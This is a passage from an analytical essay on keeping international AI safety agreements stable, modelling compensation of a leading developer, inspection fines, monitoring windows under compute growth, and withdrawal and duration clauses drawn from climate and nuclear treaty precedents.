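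This deal would bring in a hesitant laggard, but it would not slow a hesitant leader, which would continue its research and give up only some of its secrets. The leader might still become more careful, because nobody would be close to overtaking it with a riskier system. A group of middle powers could find the deal attractive if the leader offered it. The United States is currently tightening chip controls instead and increasing protection against copying by Chinese developers.

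### Who could pay a leader enough?

The Kyoto Protocol gives a rough idea of what keeping the United States in might have cost. Böhringer and Vogt estimate that the original targets, without permit trading, would have cost Americans $92 per person a year. Trading and looser targets would have reduced this to $49, which they conclude was still more than American voters were willing to pay. For about 300 million people, $49 each comes to roughly $15 billion a year, the most other countries would have needed to offer to cover the whole cost.

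Nobody offered to pay this. Under the treaty, the United States would instead have paid Russia and its neighbours for permits. Böhringer and Vogt expected consumption in the former Soviet Union to rise by 2.8% if the United States took part, mostly because of these sales.

An AI leader would be more expensive to compensate, because it would want payment for giving up part of its lead as well as for lost sales. Only the leader would know how much that lead was worth, so it could exaggerate the amount. The members would also strengthen a rival if they compensated it with chips, electricity or researchers, unless they could make sure these went into safety work.

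Unlike middle powers, the other great power can offer its own restraint. An American government that fears China's progress might slow down in exchange for verified limits on Chinese laboratories, even if money would not persuade it. China would also give something up, but it would get the same kind of benefit in return. Middle powers could add smaller inducements, such as chipmaking machines or help with inspections.

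### Fines that deter cheating can deter joining

A developer may still cheat after joining, and this is hard to prevent. In a simple model from 2026, a larger fine discourages cheating but also makes honest developers more reluctant to join, because inspectors sometimes punish the wrong company.

In the model, a developer can follow the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay outside. Staying outside is worth 0. The other two options are worth:

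Following the rules: V − C − hF

Secretly cheating: V + G − H − dF

V is the value of membership, C the cost of complying, and F the fine. G is the extra gain from cheating, and H is the cost of hiding it. Inspectors fine a cheating developer with probability d and an honest one with probability h.

For a developer to join and follow the rules, the fine must be within a certain range:

(G + C − H) / (d − h) < F < (V − C) / h

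With invented values of V = 0.48, C = 0.20, G = 0.35, H = 0.10, d = 50% and h = 6%, the fine has to be at least 1.02 to deter cheating and at most 4.67 to avoid keeping honest developers out.

The value of membership, V, also depends on who else joins. In the model, V is 0.80 times the share of frontier AI capacity that members hold and inspectors can verify. The value of 0.48 assumes a share of 60%. If a leader with half of that verifiable capacity stays out, the share falls to 30% and V falls to 0.24. Honest developers will then join only if the fine is below 0.67, but deterring cheats still takes a fine above 1.02. No fine can do both, so the leader's absence can break the agreement for everyone else.

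Members can fix this by improving inspection or penalizing outsiders. If inspectors halve their rate of wrongful fines to 3%, any fine between 0.96 and 1.33 works. If exclusion from members' markets lowers the value of staying outside from 0 to −0.05, the range becomes 1.02 to 1.50. Better inspection may be safer, since it gives the leader nothing to retaliate against.

In the model, staying outside is worth the same however many others join. V can therefore include only benefits that outsiders do not get, such as market access and shared technology. It excludes the benefit of a safer world, which outsiders also enjoy. The model also leaves out any competitive advantage a developer gains by staying outside while others hold back, so it probably understates how hard it would be to keep developers in the agreement.

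### When the abstainer is also the largest market

The size of a leader's home market determines how much foreign customers can demand of it. In an invented example, a leader would lose 20 a year by joining and values the members' restraint at 8. Unless it joins, the members can bar its products, refuse to restrain themselves, or do both. The table shows how much the leader would lose by refusing if it sells mostly abroad or mostly at home.

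| | Sells mostly abroad | Sells mostly at home |
|---|---|---|
| Members bar its products | 25 | 10 |
| Members do nothing without it | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 33 | 18 |
| Payment needed if members do both | None | More than 2 |

A trade ban alone would bring in the leader that depends on foreign customers. The leader with the larger home market would stay out despite the ban. If the members combined the ban with a participation clause, they would have to pay this leader only a little over 2, instead of 20, to join.

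Those threats also have to be credible. If a leader refuses to join, a ban leaves the members with weaker AI tools and may start a trade war. The leader can see this and may expect the members to drop the ban before it does any damage. A participation clause is more credible if the members would not want to restrain themselves without the leader anyway, but then they also lose any safety they could have achieved alone.

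The clause gives the leader a much stronger reason to join if the other great power is a member. If the leader values that country's restraint at 30 instead of 8, the risk of losing it is enough to make joining worthwhile, even without a ban or a payment. The threat is also easier to believe, because in most race models a great power would not hold back while its main rival raced. A clause requiring both the United States and China is therefore more promising than trade penalties from smaller countries, provided that the two powers value each other's restraint highly enough and can verify it.

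A company that stays out is easier to bring in than a state, because a government can control who sells in its market. The United States could require every developer to pass the same safety tests before selling models there or winning government contracts. An American company could not then avoid the rules by relying on its large home market, and few foreign companies would want to give up American customers.

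## What keeps a signatory from leaving later?

A country can benefit from joining an agreement and still do better by leaving a few years later, if staying in puts it further behind a developer outside the agreement each year. Suppose, with invented figures, that a signatory gains 45 a year in safety by staying rather than leaving, and gives up 30 a year to comply. It also loses 5 to the outside developer in the first year, and this loss grows by 4 each year as the developer pulls further ahead. Staying leaves the signatory better off by 10 in the first year, 6 in the second and 2 in the third. In the fourth year it is worse off by 2, and that shortfall grows by 4 each year.

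Other changes can weaken a signatory's reasons to stay. Cheaper chips and better algorithms make any limit easier to evade. An election can bring in a government that never wanted the agreement, as happened in the United States with the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. A member may also suspect another of secretly breaking the rules. Lawful withdrawal gives the others warning, but a secret project gives them no time to respond unless inspectors find it.

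### How much monitoring members will accept

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop improving their AI while continuing safety research. One country is six months ahead of the other. Each country's payoff, in arbitrary units, depends on what both countries do.

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It secretly advances and the other responds too late | 3.2 |
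| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the other advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors find a secret project in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up racing, so the cheating country gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. The time inspectors have to find the project is called the response window. When the follower cheats, the window is the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart.

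Monitoring intensity, m, is the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret project, in findings per month. (It does not count inspections.) The chance that they find nothing during a window of w months is e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay if

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

Therefore, m must be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or about 0.383/w. The 0.383 measures the temptation to cheat and has no unit, so if w is in months, m is in findings per month.

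With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. Inspectors would then have only a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time, but that is enough to deter a signatory who would gain 0.7 by cheating successfully and lose 1.5 if caught.

The countries must also be willing to accept the monitoring. In the example, monitoring at intensity m reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. Neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so the highest acceptable intensity is 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

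Monitoring just strong enough to deter a rational government from cheating gives little protection against one that cheats anyway, because its project would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% with a 12-month window would require a monitoring level m of about 0.19, more than three times the level either country would pay for.

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so 6.9 months is not an estimate for any real agreement. The monitoring cost also includes only resources, not the risk of inspectors seeing military secrets. That risk could make a government refuse even monitoring that needs few resources.

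### How compute growth shortens the window

During the pause, neither country improves its models, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every 12 months because of diminishing returns. A secret project that starts late in the pause has more chips than one that starts early, so it closes the same gap in less time.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
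|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. The gap between the two countries' models is still the same as on the first day, so anyone watching only that gap would miss the change. For comparison, the pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario lasts five years.

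The follower initially needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it runs out of these ideas to adopt as it catches up. A follower that had as much compute as the leader and didn't need the leader's ideas would catch up in 4.4 months. At the monitoring cost in this example, such close rivals could not sustain an agreement even at the start.

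The date also changes with the other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries also verify that they do the same safety research | 25.5 |

In this model, the window shrinks because compute grows, so a treaty that also stopped members from adding chips would keep it from shrinking. Members would give up much more, though, because they couldn't use those chips for anything else either.

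The model assumes that it is decisive if the follower overtakes the paused leader, and this assumption matters as much as the numbers. With Gan's figures, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If only being first to build that AI counted, the follower would gain nothing by cheating.

The leader must also be willing to restart development when it finds a secret project. In the scenario behind the model, a race that begins at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. Gan finds that the leader would rather keep waiting at that level of risk, so the threat of a restart doesn't deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to be believable, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

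### Adding a party that stays out

In Gan's model, both countries are members of the agreement and nobody else develops frontier AI. Adding an outsider that does could make the agreement end sooner or last longer, depending on when the outsider adds to the danger.

Gan puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if both members pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both race. Suppose a developer outside the agreement adds five percentage points to that risk only when both members pause, perhaps because it could not keep up with a member that raced. The value of pausing then falls from 2.5 to 2.35. The members need a window of 9.8 months, and the agreement holds until roughly month 8 instead of month 19.

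If the abstainer instead adds five points of risk whatever the members do, the necessary window falls to 6.1 months and the agreement lasts a few months longer than it would without one. A member that cheats successfully has the most to lose in a catastrophe, so the extra risk reduces the value of cheating more than the value of pausing.

The abstainer could also directly help a signatory that cheats. In the model, ideas stop spreading to the follower once it catches up with the paused leader. If an abstainer further ahead releases its models openly, the follower can keep learning from them, and the window will be shorter than Gan calculates. But overtaking a fellow member is worth less if the abstainer is already ahead of both.

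### Notice periods and expiry dates

Finke recommends a treaty that lasts five years. At the start, its members would set up an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them by the end of that term, they could extend the treaty for two more years or end it. A member could leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

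The four-month notice period is based on how quickly a data centre can be built. An outsider that suddenly acquired enough chips to match the members would still need somewhere to run them, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. A member that gave notice as soon as the outsider acquired the chips could therefore resume training in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

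| | When a member may leave | Notice | Reason required | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | After three years | One year | None | No end date; targets for five years, then eight |
| Paris | After three years | One year | None | No end date; new pledges every five years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | At any time | Three months | Extraordinary events that endanger its supreme interests | 25 years, then extended without limit |
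| Finke's proposal | At any time | Four months | Extraordinary events | Five years, with a possible two more |

Members can leave the climate treaties for any reason after a waiting period. They can leave the nuclear treaty more quickly, but they must give their reasons. A waiting period suits climate policy because one more year of emissions changes little. A year is a very long time in AI, where the average American lead over China is shorter than that.

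The delay before a member can leave the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement could outlast the government that wanted to leave, as almost happened with the first American withdrawal from Paris. A shorter notice period gives the other members less time to change a government's mind, but it can still help. North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and suspended the withdrawal before it took effect, though it announced its withdrawal again in 2003.

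A member can also use a notice period to escape its obligations, as when Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in time to avoid accounting for its excess emissions. An AI developer's government might likewise give notice when inspectors begin to ask about a suspicious data centre. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a member at war when its notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. An AI treaty could similarly keep a member bound until inspectors finish an open investigation.

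Members need a way to respond to a proven violation that is faster than withdrawing from the agreement. In Gan's example, the agreement would hold only until about month 4 if members had to wait four months before restarting.

Strict exit terms keep a country in the treaty but don't make it comply. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) points out that democracies have signed hundreds of environmental agreements, most of which lack effective monitoring or enforcement. A country can stop complying without leaving. Russia, for example, suspended its participation in New START, a now-expired nuclear arms treaty with the United States.

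### Duties that depend on what an outsider does

Members often leave because of something an outsider has done or might do. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had signed with the Soviet Union to limit missile defences. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against future attacks by terrorists and "rogue states", which were not parties to it.

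General treaty law gives members little help if an outsider suddenly has a chance of overtaking them. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks this might qualify. But the rule applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee. Anyone negotiating an AI treaty without a leading developer would foresee this one, so the treaty itself should specify what happens.

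A treaty could name an outsider and release members from a limit if that outsider crosses a threshold, such as training a model with ten times the permitted compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have put similar clauses in their own safety policies. Such a clause makes joining less risky, because members know they won't have to hold back while the outsider's lead grows indefinitely.

A naval treaty offers a precedent for loosening limits without abandoning them. Britain, the United States and France agreed in 1936 to build no battleships above 35,000 tons. Japan had walked out of the talks, so the treaty let members exceed the limit if an outsider did. In 1938 Japan, which was building ships of more than 60,000 tons, refused to say whether its new ships were above the limit, and the three members raised their limit to 45,000 tons.

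An AI coalition would be uncertain about an outsider's progress, because its inspectors have no access to the outsider's data centres. A member that wants to resume training would have a reason to exaggerate that progress. But if the treaty requires solid proof before members can resume, the outsider may be far ahead by the time anyone can provide it. Members could let an independent panel decide whether training can resume, with a deadline short enough that they don't lose their position while waiting.

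Whether a limit lapses should also depend on its type. If an outsider trains a much larger model, members have a stronger case for resuming training than for dropping safety tests, which cost little and still protect their citizens. A clause that releases members from all their obligations would let one outsider end the agreement.

### How the length of a treaty affects who joins

*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) finds that a treaty can attract many more members if they can choose how long it lasts. In the paper's model, countries cut emissions and also invest in green technology. A country that has invested heavily can cut emissions cheaply, so other countries will ask it to cut more in the next round of negotiations. Members expect this and invest less when a treaty is about to expire, which economists call a hold-up problem.

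Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* explains how this problem can discourage free riding. Members choose the treaty's length after they see who has joined. If everyone they expected has joined, they sign a long treaty. If one country stays out and they expect it to join later, they may sign a short treaty and wait. The short treaty reduces investment, which also harms the country that stayed out.

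Suppose there are ten expected members, and a country acting alone would build up one unit of green technology. Under a long treaty with all ten, each builds up ten units. If one refuses and the treaty sets investment as well as emissions, the remaining nine still build up nine units each. If the treaty covers only emissions and lasts one period, they build up only one unit each. Refusing therefore does much more damage in the second case, which gives the tenth country a stronger reason to join.

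Harstad's formulas give the largest coalition that can hold together. If countries value the next period at 90% of the present one, the limit is 21 members when the costs of green technology and of using less energy rise equally fast, but only six when the cost of technology rises 1.5 times as fast as the cost of using less energy. If negotiators fix the treaty's length in advance, no more than three countries join in either case.

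This counts against announcing a five-year term before anyone joins, as Finke's proposal might do. But the result depends on investment being slow. Eichner and Kollenbach's reply, *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, adds a technology that countries can build quickly, such as solar power. If it is cheap enough, members don't cut investment much before the treaty expires. A short treaty is then no longer a threat, and membership is again limited to three.

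The theory only partly fits a hesitant leader in AI. Members sign a short treaty because they expect the missing country to return, so they have no reason to wait for a leader that has refused permanently. A leading developer might also welcome lower investment by its rivals, whereas in the climate model lower investment hurts every country.

### Easy exit against lasting investment

Members invest in compliance only if they expect the agreement to last. Suppose a country can spend 12 on inspection equipment that would cut its compliance costs by 5 a year for five years. If the agreement has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, the expected saving is about 18, so the country buys the equipment. If easier exit raises that chance to 30%, the expected saving falls below 10 and the country doesn't buy it. Its compliance costs then stay high, which gives it another reason to leave.

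A fixed expiry date has a similar effect. Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to end could use the last months to prepare for a burst of training. As a treaty nears its end, members might therefore spend less on inspection and safety while they stockpile chips.

A long commitment can keep cautious countries out, and nobody knows what limits will make sense in ten years. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) shows that the best commitment length is longer when the hold-up problem is severe and shorter when the future is more uncertain. Both conditions apply strongly to AI, so the theory does not settle whether a five-year commitment is too long or too short.

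Regular reviews can reduce the conflict if the old limits remain in force until members agree on new ones. Harstad finds that members then keep investing, because a country that has not prepared will find the old limits hard to meet and will bargain from a weak position. But under Finke's terms, the agreement can end if the members disagree after five years, so a member that wants to race could end it by rejecting every proposal.

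Standing limits would be risky if an outsider were catching up, since any one member could block a necessary change. They would work better with a clause that releases members from the training limit when the outsider crosses a stated threshold. Members would then no longer need ordinary withdrawal to protect themselves from the outsider, so it could require more than four months' notice. The longer notice period would give members more confidence to pay for inspectors and safety research, but a new government that simply disliked the agreement would have to wait longer to leave and might be more tempted to cheat.

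Exit terms probably matter less than whether members still gain from the agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, yet by Finke's count in July 2026, North Korea was the only one of about 190 members to have used that right. Most of the others did not want to build nuclear weapons. A signatory to an AI safety agreement would have a much stronger reason to leave if it fell further behind an unrestrained developer every month.
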